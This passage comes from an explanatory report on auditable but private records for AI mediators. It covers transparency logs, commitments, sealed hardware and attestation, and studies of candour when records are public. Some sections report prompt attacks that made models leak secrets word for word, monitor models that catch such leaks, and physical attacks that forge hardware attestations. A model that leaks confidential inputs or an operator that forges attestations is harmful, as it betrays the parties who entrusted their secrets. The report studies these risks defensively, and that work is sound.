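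A witness never reads the entries, so whoever ran one for Aster and Birch's mediator would learn little more than how fast the log was growing. A witness stores only one checkpoint per log, which makes it cheap to run. But independent witnesses are still scarce. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted people around the world hold 15 small witness devices, but all the devices depend on the reputation of one team at Google. That team runs test witnesses and was still preparing its production witness in 2026. One of the three witnesses in Valsorda's directory belongs to his own company. A mediator's operator could have its log witnessed today, but the parties should check who runs the witnesses.

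### Turning private messages into log entries

Certificate logs publish their entries in full, and even there some companies objected. Customers of the certificate authority DigiCert used to keep certificates out of the logs when they contained private domain names, until the company began logging all its new public certificates in June 2026. A mediator can't publish its entries at all, so it would log a commitment to each message instead. For Aster's limit, this would take three steps:

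1. Aster's software commits to the message "4 million" and sends the mediator the message, the random number and the commitment.
2. The operator checks that the commitment matches, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt. The receipt gives the time and a running count of the messages in Aster's channel.
3. After the witnesses sign the next checkpoint, the operator sends Aster an inclusion proof, which Aster keeps with the message, the random number and the receipt.

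Messages from the mediator to Aster work the same way, except that the operator picks the random number and sends it with the message. If Aster later needs to prove what it disclosed, it reveals the message, the random number and the inclusion proof. Birch's entries stay closed, and Aster doesn't need a key from anybody. If the operator issues a receipt but can't produce the matching entry, the signed receipt is evidence of misconduct.

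Without the random number, the inclusion proofs could reveal a price. Aster's proof for entry 3 contains H4, the hash of entry 4. If that entry were a bare hash of "6 million", Aster could hash every whole-dollar price up to 10 million in seconds to find the match. With a 128-bit random number, each price has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible commitments, and a computer making a trillion guesses a second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. Every message also needs a fresh random number, or two identical messages would produce identical entries.

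Commitments still show how many messages there were and when they arrived. The operator can limit this by publishing only the checkpoints and giving each company proofs for its own entries.

### Recent designs for AI agents

Several designs from 2026 apply these ideas to the actions of AI agents. None of them concerns mediation, but their rules about who may read the record are relevant to it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) stores each action as an entry with eight fields, including what the model proposed, which safety rules it passed, who approved it and what changed as a result. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some model providers may forbid logging it. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The software groups entries into batches of 100, builds a hash tree over each batch, derives a 32-byte value from the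 root and posts that value to a public blockchain. The blockchain serves the same purpose as the witnesses, since everyone who looks at it sees the same value.

They tested the recorder by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated actions at ten places. Linking each entry to the previous one exposed nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed those to the last entry, because no later entry linked back to it. Adding the hash tree exposed those too, but detecting a second version of the log required the public values. Posting the values for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, so a mediation with 500 messages would cost about a cent.

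The public values reveal nothing about the contents, which the operator encrypts with a separate key for each entry. An auditor investigating three entries gets three keys. But the operator holds the master key and decides who gets the others, so Aster would need the operator's cooperation to read anything it had not saved itself.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) presents a system for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation keeps its own signed log of the actions it allowed, with the tool's inputs stored only as hashes. In a short test, the system detected every edit to an entry but missed deletions from the end of the log, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Anyone with the organisation's signing key could also rewrite the whole log and still pass the checks. Nguyen and Husain suggest using outside witnesses but have not built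 them. The running count on Aster's receipts would expose a shortened log, at least for messages that Aster had sent or received.

Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, tries to keep private data from reaching the log's operator. Before a company's agent sends an email, the service that approves the action may receive the recipient's domain but not the full address or the subject line. The agent's own software hashes the full details before removing any, and the log stores that hash. Of the 19 kinds of data in Oswal's test set, 11 reach the service unchanged, six in a reduced form and two not at all.

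One of the early filters was supposed to remove identifying numbers from file names, but it missed "patient-record-778812" because the number was attached to words. Oswal now drops the whole file name. For the same reason, an operator that wants to give a regulator a trimmed version of the mediator's reasoning is safer leaving out a whole passage than deleting only the figures from it.

| Design | What the log holds | Who can read the contents |
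|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hashes and basic details such as the time, with the encrypted contents stored separately | The operator, and anyone it gives a key |
| Nguyen and Husain | Identity, model, time and tool, plus a hash of the inputs | Nobody from the log alone |
| Oswal | A hash of the full details and a few reduced facts | The company whose agent acted, if it kept a copy |

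All three appear to hash the data without adding a random number. Oswal counts this as an advantage because an auditor who has a candidate set of details can check whether it matches. But anyone else who can read the log can test guesses too. That may not matter when an entry includes a long email, but it would matter if the only unknown were a price.

An AI mediator has to see the two limits to bargain with them, so Oswal's method would keep them out of the log but wouldn't hide them from the operator. One benefit of the operator's knowledge is that Aster's mediator, which receives the message itself, can refuse a commitment that doesn't match it. In Oswal's system, an agent could submit a hash of details it never used, and the service couldn't tell.

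### Permanent entries and the duty to delete

Oswal objects to encrypting the whole record and putting it in a permanent log, because whoever holds the key can still read it, and for an audit log the keyholder is usually "the party whose behaviour is under audit". The key can also leak years later, when nobody can take the encrypted text back.

A permanent log also conflicts with duties to delete data. WIPO's mediation rules require everyone to destroy their notes of the meetings, and European data protection law often entitles people to have their personal data erased. If an operator removes an entry from a hash tree, the recomputed root no longer matches the original, so the deletion looks like tampering.

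The usual answer is to keep the contents outside the log, where they can be deleted. If Aster and the operator both destroy the message "4 million" and its random number, the log still contains a commitment, but nobody can connect it to a price. Similarly, Valsorda's directory can't remove a user's entries, but it can stop giving out the value that links them to an email address. Anyone who saved that value earlier can still find the old entries.

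Deletion also has to reach every key and copy. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, destroying the key to a single entry doesn't make that entry unreadable, because the operator can recalculate the key from the one for the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying the right keys would satisfy European law. Compliance may depend on how much the remaining details reveal.

Under this arrangement, the operator can delete the private channels on the agreed date, while Aster keeps its own messages and receipts for as long as it thinks it might need them. If Aster discovers a leak after that date, it can still prove what it disclosed and when, which it couldn't do if everything were deleted. But it can't prove what the mediator told Birch unless Birch kept a copy and agrees to produce it.

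### Proving that the mediator used its formula

So far, the proofs have shown only that nobody changed the record. In some cases the operator can also prove that the mediator followed its rule. If the rule is to propose the midpoint, a price of 5 million is correct only when the two limits add up to 10 million. The operator can prove this without opening either commitment, provided the companies use a kind devised by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen instead of a hash. A toy version commits to a number *x* with a random number *r* by calculating

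2ˣ × 3ʳ (modulo 23).

Aster commits to its limit of 4 (in millions) with the random number 3. That gives 16 × 27 = 432, which leaves a remainder of 18 after division by 23. Birch commits to 6 with the random number 5, which gives 64 × 243 = 15,552 and a remainder of 4. The published commitments are 18 and 4. Every limit from 0 to 10 has some random number that produces 18, so no one can learn anything about Aster's limit from the commitment alone.

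Multiplying two powers of the same number adds their exponents. The product of the two commitments is therefore a commitment to the sum of the limits, using the sum of the random numbers. The operator announces that the random numbers add up to 8. Anyone can now check the midpoint:

- 18 × 4 = 72, which leaves 3.
- 2¹⁰ × 3⁸ = 6,718,464, which also leaves 3.

The two results agree, so the limits add up to 10 and the midpoint is 5. A real system uses far larger numbers, chosen so that nobody can open a commitment to a different figure. Birch can still subtract its own 6 from 10 to find Aster's limit, but it could have worked that out anyway from a proposal it knew to be the midpoint.

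A rule that hides the limits better, such as drawing a price at random from the middle half of the range, needs a more general zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The operator would have to prove that the price was in the right range and that it hadn't rigged the draw. Oswal would like a similar proof that an agent's software removed the right data, but has not built one. This is partly because checking text this way takes a lot of computation and the service has to answer quickly.

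A mediator that weighs deadlines and payment terms has no short formula to check. If it is a large language model, the proof would have to cover billions of calculations for every word it wrote. Even then, the proof would establish only that this model produced this proposal from these inputs. Aster might still think the model had bad judgement, and no calculation could settle that. Somebody would have to read the case, so the reviewer and the custodian would still be needed.

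### False and missing entries

A log preserves what the operator wrote, whether or not it was true. Suppose the mediator proposes 4.1 million because Birch is a regular customer, and the operator logs a made-up reason about shipping costs. Every proof will still check out. Supporters can reply that the operator has to invent its story before anyone complains. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a log that adds one entry a second and publishes a value after every 100 entries leaves the operator less than two minutes to change an entry. The story also has to fit the messages for which Aster and Birch hold receipts. These limits make it hard for an operator to cover up last month's mistake, but not to log a false reason if it planned to cheat from the start.

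The operator might also leave something out of the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee completeness. Certificate Transparency largely solved this problem by having browsers reject unlogged certificates. Aster and Birch could similarly set up their software to reject any proposal that arrived without a receipt, and the operator would then have to log every official message. But this wouldn't stop a leak, because Birch would still benefit from an unlogged tip about Aster's limit.

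A leak may stay hidden even if it is logged. If the mediator tells Birch that the seller "has more room than it admits", the log will contain a commitment to that sentence, but only Birch and the operator can open it, and both would prefer not to. If the operator can't or won't open an entry, the contract should count that against the operator, as with entries missing from a custodian's record, even if the operator claims to have lost the message. Valsorda warns about a similar problem in his directory, where losing an original key would look exactly like hiding a malicious one.

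### The rule applied to Aster and Birch

For the price negotiation, the operator would publish the mediator's general instructions in full and a witnessed checkpoint every minute or so. Aster and Birch would each keep their own messages, random numbers and receipts. If there was a published formula, every proposal they received would come with a proof that it followed the formula.

Suppose Aster suspects that the operator changed the instructions halfway through. It can compare Monday's instructions with Friday's and check both against the log, without a reviewer and without learning anything about Birch. If the mediator recorded Aster's limit as 3 million by mistake, Aster can open its own entry and show that it wrote 4 million. If Birch offers 4.05 million the day after Aster disclosed its limit, Aster can prove the timing but not that the limit was leaked. A reviewer would still have to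 open the messages to Birch, and both companies could use the log to confirm that the reviewer was reading the original text.

Proofs are a poor substitute for reading the record when an AI arbitrator decides who pays for the damaged delivery, because Aster can't answer an accusation if it can see only a commitment to it. The log is more useful for checking the arbitrator's own work. It could hold commitments to the AI's draft, the human arbitrator's edits and any instructions staff gave the system during the case. If a party later claimed that the human review was a sham, a court could order those entries opened and confirm that nobody had rewritten them after the complaint.

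The operator has still read both limits. It could privately tell another supplier Birch's 6 million figure, and every proof it had published would remain valid.

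## The case for sealed hardware that keeps no readable record

The fifth position is to run the mediator in a trusted execution environment, sealed off even from the machine's owner, and to erase the mediator's memory when the mediation ends. The operator can't sell Birch's 6 million figure because it never sees the number.

Aster and Birch don't need a mediator for very simple questions, such as whether Birch's limit is higher than Aster's. Cryptographers call this the millionaires' problem, after two rich people who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes, and Andrew Yao published a solution in 1982. Such methods, known as secure multi-party computation, let the two companies exchange encrypted messages and learn only the answer. But these methods need an exact formula, and they generally get slower as the formula gets longer. A language model that weighs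 deadlines against payment terms amounts to a formula with billions of steps. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a system that needs about five minutes to produce one token, a word or part of a word, with a fairly small model. At that speed, a proposal of 100 tokens would take more than eight hours.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, suggest using an AI model as the trusted third party where cryptography is too slow. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, the inputs it will accept and the outputs it may give. To learn which of them is richer, two millionaires would each enter their wealth as a whole number, and the model could reply only "first" or "second". In a more ambitious example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its users'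 data insecurely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. The model reads the company's code and databases but can output only yes or no.

### Three conditions

The model must keep nothing from one case to the next, so that a supplier negotiating with Birch next month can't get the 6 million figure out of the mediator, however cleverly it asks. A server can do this by clearing its memory and restarting, although Shumailov and colleagues noted in early 2025 that sealed graphics processors had no built-in way to guarantee it. A negotiation that lasts a week makes this harder, because the mediator still needs Monday's messages from Aster on Friday. The program could encrypt the messages between sessions with a key that never leaves the sealed hardware, and destroy the key when the negotiation ends.

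The parties can also fix in advance the only routes by which information enters and leaves. Aster and Birch might restrict the output to "no deal" or a price in steps of 100,000. The model then couldn't write to Birch that the seller "has more room than it admits". A price can still reveal a secret, as the midpoint does. A yes-or-no answer reveals much less, provided Birch can't keep asking.

Finally, the model must be honest and good enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, to check whether colourings of 1,000 random networks were valid, meaning that no two linked points shared a colour. It was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the valid colourings, though newer models are far more capable. Gemini more often succeeded in writing correct code for the check, which suggests that a mediator could leave the arithmetic to ordinary code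 and use the model to work out terms.

### How Aster checks the program

Before Aster types in its limit, it needs to know that the machine is running the agreed program. Each genuine processor of this kind holds a secret signing key, and its maker vouches for the matching public key. An attestation uses that key as follows:

1. Aster's software picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
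2. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash together with the nonce.
3. Aster's software checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.
4. If everything matches, the software encrypts Aster's limit so that only the sealed program can decrypt it.

Without the nonce, the operator could save an attestation of the agreed program on Monday, load a different program on Tuesday, and send Monday's attestation to Aster.

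A valid attestation still leaves Aster trusting the chip maker, the program and the model.

| Aster relies on | What it can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker | The signature comes from a key the maker vouches for | The maker kept its keys safe and the seal works |
| The program | Its hash matches the agreed version | Somebody has read the code and found nothing harmful |
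| The model | The hash of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | It is fair, competent and hard to trick |

A program's hash is useful only if somebody can inspect the code behind it, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that sealed hardware largely restricts the parties to open models and open-source software. They suggest that a public model could inspect a company's private code inside the seal and report any problems, but they call this only a "soft guarantee". Using an open model as the mediator also has a drawback, because Birch could download it and practise tricking it before the negotiation.

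### What the first working version leaked

Duddu and He built the first working system of this kind, using three small open models on an Nvidia graphics processor in its sealed mode. They tried three applications. In the first, several parties asked questions about somebody else's private document. In the second, the model read several parties' private collections and named only the categories the collections shared, such as types of drug that every clinic prescribed. The third used a private database to answer questions without letting the server see which records were relevant.

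The seal stops the operator from reading the machine's memory, but the model can still put a secret in its answer. When Duddu and He attacked the unprotected models with prompts designed to extract secrets from the documents, two of the three revealed the secrets word for word every time. Duddu and He therefore added two defences. The first, latent adversarial training, alters the model's internal calculations to make it as likely as possible to reveal a secret, and trains it to withhold the secret anyway. The second is a separate model that reads every answer and, if it finds a leaked secret, rewrites the answer to remove it.

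The table gives the share of answers that leaked in the document application, as a range across the three models. The indirect requests asked the model to describe a secret or spell it out.

| Type of request and leak | Unprotected | After the training | With the monitor as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, word for word | 57–100% | 11–18% | 1% |
| Attack, including paraphrases | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
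| Indirect request, word for word | 22–63% | 14–33% | 1–5% |
| Indirect request, including paraphrases | 49–66% | 19–34% | 2–5% |

In one case, the training backfired and made Google's gemma-2-9b more likely to repeat a secret when asked indirectly. Leaks rose from 22% to 33%, and the monitor brought them down to 5%. The other two applications also ended with rates no higher than 5%.

With the defences in place, accuracy scores for answers about documents fell by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but gemma-2-9b's score for finding common categories dropped from 0.78 to 0.64. All three models also scored lower on unrelated general questions, by up to 5.3 percentage points. The monitor added 8.6 seconds of checking to an answer that took two or three seconds, and another 29.4 seconds if it had to rewrite the answer. Hiding which database records mattered slowed the system even more, because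 the model had to read every record for every question. With 80 records, that took roughly 27 times as long as an ordinary search.

Leaks would probably be more common in a price negotiation than these rates suggest. Duddu and He marked the secrets with a Microsoft tool that looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. They acknowledge that a secret the tool missed never counted as a leak. Aster's 4 million would not have been on the list of secrets unless somebody had added it. Birch could also keep rephrasing its request. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, Birch would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Restricting the output to a price and a few standard terms seems safer than relying on a monitor to catch every hint.

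The attestations are the more impressive part. One identifies the model by the hash of its weights, and another fixes each party's input. A third links the model, its standing instructions, the inputs and the output, so Aster could confirm that a proposal of 5 million came from the agreed model, following the agreed instructions and using the limit Aster had submitted. Separate attestations cover the monitor's verdict and any rewriting. Unlike a mathematical proof of the same facts, the attestations took little computing time, adding at most 0.13% to the running time in the document application. If the input is a price, Aster's software would have to add a random number to it first, because the attestation hashes the input alone.

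### Agents that have to believe the seal

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest design to the Aster and Birch negotiation. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but an investor who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. In the paper's scheme, each side sends an AI agent into sealed hardware. The inventor's agent reveals everything, and the two agents bargain. If both accept a price, the program releases the invention and the payment. Otherwise it deletes the session.

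Suppose an invention is worth 10 million with the investor's help and 4 million without it. In the model, an inventor without sealed hardware reveals nothing and keeps the 4 million. With sealed hardware, the agents split the extra 6 million equally, so the inventor gets 7 million and the investor gets 3 million. Since real agents make mistakes, the investor's agent has a fixed budget and the inventor's agent can reject a poor offer. Birch could likewise set a budget so that a confused or manipulated agent never paid more than 6 million.

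The scheme works only if the agents share confidential information with each other. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models act as the inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.30 when the prompt said the conversation was not sealed and 0.45 when it said it was. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09. The effect of a successful attestation varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but three models revealed less. If Aster sent an agent like those three, it might pay for the seal and still have its agent withhold the limit. A direct instruction to disclose the figure once the attestation passed might solve this, but Bottazzi and Park didn't test one.

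### Services that publish their software

Apple has run a large service on similar principles since 2024. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and its servers delete the data after answering. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote access that would let staff read a request while fixing a fault. Apple lists the hash of every software version in a public transparency log. A user's phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log, so Apple can't secretly run a special version for one person.

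Researchers can download the software and compare it with the log, but Apple may take up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it. Apple also publishes only some of the source code, so researchers have to work out much of what the software does from its machine-readable form. Ordinary users rely on researchers to do this, and they can't check for themselves that nobody has tampered with the servers. Apple takes images of each server's components before sealing it and inspects them again at the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process.

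In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel and Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. It also describes attestations that depend on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data if compromised. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

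Apple's task is easier than a mediator's in one important way, because the answer goes back to the person who supplied the data, so it can't reveal that data to a rival.

### Who can touch the machine

In 2025, researchers published attacks that let someone with physical access to a server get past the seal and forge attestations. The attacks worked on recent Intel and AMD processors, and SecurityWeek reported that they also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. The Hacker News found no evidence that the attacks had been used outside the laboratory. AMD does fix flaws that an administrator could exploit without touching the machine, as AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* shows.

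This is a serious problem for a mediator because its owner is best placed to attack the server. An operator that forged an attestation could run the mediator on an ordinary computer and read both limits, and Aster's software would report no problem.

One remedy is to rent the server from a large cloud company. The company's guards would keep the operator out, and its business would suffer if it helped the operator get in. But an ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its sealed servers, and an employee of the blockchain company Ritual points out in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that anyone could run it in a basement and produce an attestation that looks the same. Intel has designed a way for a hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools were not yet available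 when the post appeared in 2026.

Stephenson and colleagues accept that hardware can fail and calculate how valuable a secret it can protect. They split the secret among machines from different providers, so that *k* of them must collude to recover it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting each provider's breach and *C* the penalty. Collusion doesn't pay if the secret is worth no more than

*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

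Learning Aster's limit would be worth up to 950,000 to Birch, the difference between prices of 5 million and 4.05 million. With a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 1 million, a single provider could safely hold a secret worth only about 111,000. Splitting the secret so that three providers would have to collude would raise that to about 1.1 million, enough to cover Aster's limit. But a language model normally needs the whole figure in one place to bargain with it, so splitting protects the limit better in storage than during the negotiation. The chance of detection may also be lower than 10% if the operator owns the building.

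### When nothing is left to prove a leak

Suppose the seal holds, but the model hints to Birch that Aster would take less. Once the program has erased the session, Aster's only evidence is Birch's suspiciously low offer. If a custodian had kept the logs, its reviewer could have found the hint.

One reply is that the sealed program can give each company signed receipts for its own messages, much like those the operator issues under the previous position. Aster could then prove what it disclosed, what the mediator proposed and which instructions the mediator was following. But Birch would hold the only copy of the hint and have no reason to share it.

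A better reply is to check the record before erasing it. A second model inside the sealed hardware could read every message and report only "leak" or "no leak" to both companies, much like the yes-or-no audit that Shumailov and colleagues propose for regulators. It would cost far less than a human reviewer, so every mediation could have one. It might also miss the same leaks as the mediator, which is partly why Duddu and He chose a monitor from a different developer. Aster would have to accept a verdict without reasons, which would be harder if the verdict were "no leak".

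Bias may become visible only across many cases. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that could detect it. In one use, a sealed model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and the system releases only totals with random noise added. The noise provides differential privacy, a strict limit on how much any one upload can affect the results. A mediator's totals could show that 600 of 1,000 proposals favoured the regular client. An error of a few cases would not hide that pattern but would help conceal what happened in any single mediation. Each upload also carries a policy listing the programs that may ever process it, so Aster would know which audits were possible before confiding anything.

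Both kinds of audit require the program to keep the messages for a while, at least in encrypted form. In Google's system, a sealed key service erases the keys after a set time, which makes the data unreadable. Cheu and colleagues admit that outsiders can't verify the time limit, because the service relies on the operator's clock. An operator that sets the clock wrong can't collect new data, since users' devices reject keys that appear expired or not yet valid. Operators therefore have a good reason to keep accurate time, unless they are about to close the service.

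### The rule applied to Aster and Birch

For the price negotiation, the companies would choose an open model and publish its instructions. The model could output only "no deal", a price in steps of 100,000 or terms from an agreed list. Each company would check the attestation before entering its limit. Ordinary code would draw the price from the middle half of the range, so that a single proposal wouldn't reveal the other side's exact limit.

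A sealed audit would run before each proposal went out and again at the end. The encrypted record would be kept for 90 days. If Birch offered 4.05 million during that time, Aster could request another audit of the messages to Birch, perhaps with a newer model if the original policy allowed it. After the keys were gone, Aster would have only its receipts. Ninety days wouldn't cover next year's negotiation, so two companies that trade every year might prefer a longer period or a custodian.

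The arrangement might work well even for small disputes. Major cloud companies already rent out sealed servers, and Duddu and He cite benchmarks that put the slowdown from the seal itself below 7%. Like most iPhone users, a landlord and a tenant can't read the source code they depend on, but they could rely on a public log and independent researchers if enough people used the same mediator to make it worth inspecting.

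If an AI arbitrator decides who pays for the damaged delivery, Aster has to see Birch's accusation and the reasons for the award, and a human arbitrator may have to review the draft. Erasing these records would leave the loser unable to challenge the result. Sealed hardware could still help if Aster has to prove its costs. A sealed model could compare Aster's claim with the supplier's confidential price list and report only whether the figures match. Birch would get an answer without seeing the list, and neither company would have to pay a second set of lawyers to read it.

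## Whether people say less when the record can be read

The main reason to accept the burden of sealed hardware, secrecy rules and custodians is the belief that Aster will hide its real limit from the mediator if Birch might read the log. If Aster would tell the mediator much the same thing either way, the case for secrecy is much weaker. Economists have tested this belief on students bargaining over small sums, and an accident of record-keeping at the US Federal Reserve made it possible to test it on the officials who set interest rates.

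### A mediator in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues had 144 people, mostly students, play Hörner and colleagues' game of strong and weak players. The 100 points at stake shrank to 70 if the players fought. Each player had a one in two chance of being strong in half the sessions and a one in three chance in the other half.

Everyone played under three arrangements, changing partners every round. In direct talk, the players told each other they were strong or weak, or stayed silent, and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. With the computer mediator, they sent the same messages privately to a program that followed the rule recommended by theory. The players could see the rule on the screen throughout. With the human mediator, another participant received the messages and was free to propose any split.

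| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory's best case for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half strong: weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Half strong: pairs that settled | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| A third strong: weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| A third strong: pairs that settled | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

Weak players were about twice as honest with the computer as with each other, but pairs settled no more often. The small difference in settlement rates between direct talk and the computer could easily be chance, while pairs with human mediators settled significantly less often. The mediators were untrained students who had trouble giving up. In sessions where half the players were strong, the mediators gave up 36% of the time when both players claimed to be strong, compared with 50% for the computer.

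Secrecy may not have produced the extra honesty. In the sessions with fewer strong players, the program proposed 70 to 30 only when one player had claimed to be strong and the other had admitted to being weak, so anyone offered 70 knew what the rival had said. Weak players were still more than twice as honest as in direct talk. The more likely cause is the mediator's rule, which made a false claim of strength riskier and let the rival only accept or refuse an offer, not demand more. Casella and colleagues never tried a mediator whose log both players could read, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. But it does suggest that a good rule, publicly fixed in advance, may produce some of the honesty that people credit to confidentiality.

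### How a few lies undo the gain

The theory's best case is fragile. In sessions where half the players were strong, a strong player offered 50 points would face a weak rival 42.9% of the time if everyone were honest. Fighting would then be worth exactly as much as accepting the offer.

If one weak player in ten lies, the chance that the rival is weak rises to 43.7%, and fighting is worth 50.3 points. A strong player who cares only about points should then refuse every equal split.

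A strong player also has more reason to refuse an equal split when other strong players refuse. Accepting then makes a difference only if the rival is weak, and a strong player would rather fight a weak rival. If all strong players refused, the share of pairs that settle would fall from 87.5% to about 56%, even if nobody lied.

The students didn't go that far. Honest strong players refused just over a third of the equal splits they were offered, and weak players' lies made the program itself walk away more often. Most players lost little by playing imperfectly. In these sessions, 93% of players in the strong role and 64% in the weak role came within 5% of the most they could have earned against the others. Practice may therefore do little to improve their play, because the losses are too small to notice.

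Casella and colleagues suggest changing the program so that players have a clear reason to accept its offers, even if that makes it slightly worse in theory. That seems right for a commercial mediator too, because one that offers each side only the minimum it should accept will lose deals as soon as either side suspects somebody has lied.

### Honesty that fades with practice

*Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) reports a simpler test with 456 students in Hong Kong. A sender learned whether the news was good or bad and sent a message to a receiver, who chose an action that affected both of them. Senders with good news wanted the receiver to believe it, while senders with bad news got 10 points if the receiver was sure the news was bad, 80 if the receiver wrongly believed it was good, and 130 if the receiver stayed unsure and played safe.

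In some sessions the message went straight to the receiver, and in others it went through a mechanical mediator much like Myerson's unreliable pigeon. The mediator always passed on "bad", but it changed half of the "good" messages to "bad". A receiver who saw "bad" could no longer be certain that the sender had written it, so a sender with bad news could safely admit it.

| Senders with bad news who admitted it | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
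|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 39% | 12% |
| Through the mediator | 79% | 75% |

People became much less honest in direct talk as they learned that honesty hurt them, but their honesty through the mediator barely changed. A trial of an open log with first-time users could therefore be falsely reassuring. A tenant in her first dispute might be frank in a log that her landlord can read, but companies like Aster and Birch, which negotiate every year, would soon learn to hold back.

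The players benefited from this honesty, as mediation raised their earnings moderately, and it would have raised them more if everyone had understood the mediator. About a fifth of receivers seemed to treat the message "bad" as certain, as though nobody had altered it. In the published version, *Mediated talk* (2023), Blume and colleagues report that mediation failed to help when the wording of the messages did not fit the way the mediator worked. Even when an operator's rules make candour sensible, the parties have to understand those rules before the operator can expect them to be candid.

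Noise can also protect people when there is no mediator. Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in an overview also called *Mediated Talk*, describe a survey method from 1965 called randomised response. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many companies exaggerate their limits to AI mediators. Each company privately rolls a die. If it shows one to four, the company answers "Did you exaggerate?"; otherwise, it answers "Were you honest?". If Aster says "yes", nobody else can tell which question it answered. But if 60% of the answers are "yes", and everyone followed the instructions, 80% of the companies exaggerated.

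In a laboratory test, people answered more truthfully with this method than when asked directly, but not truthfully enough for such estimates to be reliable. The method wouldn't work for Aster's limit itself, because a mediator can't find a good price using a figure that may be false.

### The transcripts the Federal Reserve had kept

The staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, taped its meetings from the 1970s onward to help write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and kept the transcripts. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, each after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew that outsiders would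 read it.

Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this by reading the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recording whether each member agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's forecasts. They were also less likely to argue against his proposal and then vote for it.

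Meade and Stasavage found no change in the votes, which the Fed had published all along. This is a useful but not very strong check on whether members had simply come round to Greenspan's views, since they would then probably have voted with him more often. Members voiced disagreement about interest rates roughly 30% of the time in these years but dissented in only about 7.5% of votes, so the dissent rate could not have fallen by much.

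Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied the same years with software that sorted the members' words into 40 topics. In the debate on interest rates, the average member spoke about 30% more words after 1993 and quoted 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members had apparently begun to read prepared speeches instead of arguing with each other.

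A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, though. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions, and the economy had also changed. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Publication should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation to build.

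Early in each meeting, members present an analysis of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. Once the record could be read, newcomers brought more figures to this part and covered more topics. Later, when members respond to the chair's proposal, newcomers spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues call the first change discipline and the second conformity. Hansen and colleagues' measure of dissenting language hardly changed across all the members, so the loss of frankness may have been narrower than Meade and Stasavage's result implies.

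To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics the other members later discussed. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. This suggests that better preparation at least made up for the lost frankness, although a measure of topics can't show whether the Fed set better interest rates.

Members might also have moved their real arguments to private conversations. Greenspan used to visit the Washington governors one by one in the week before a meeting. But the results were stronger among the presidents of the regional banks, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk to him privately.

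People still disagree about whether publishing the Fed's transcripts was worth it. Koroes (2026) reports in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* that Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, wants them released sooner to make the Fed more accountable.

### From a committee room to a dispute

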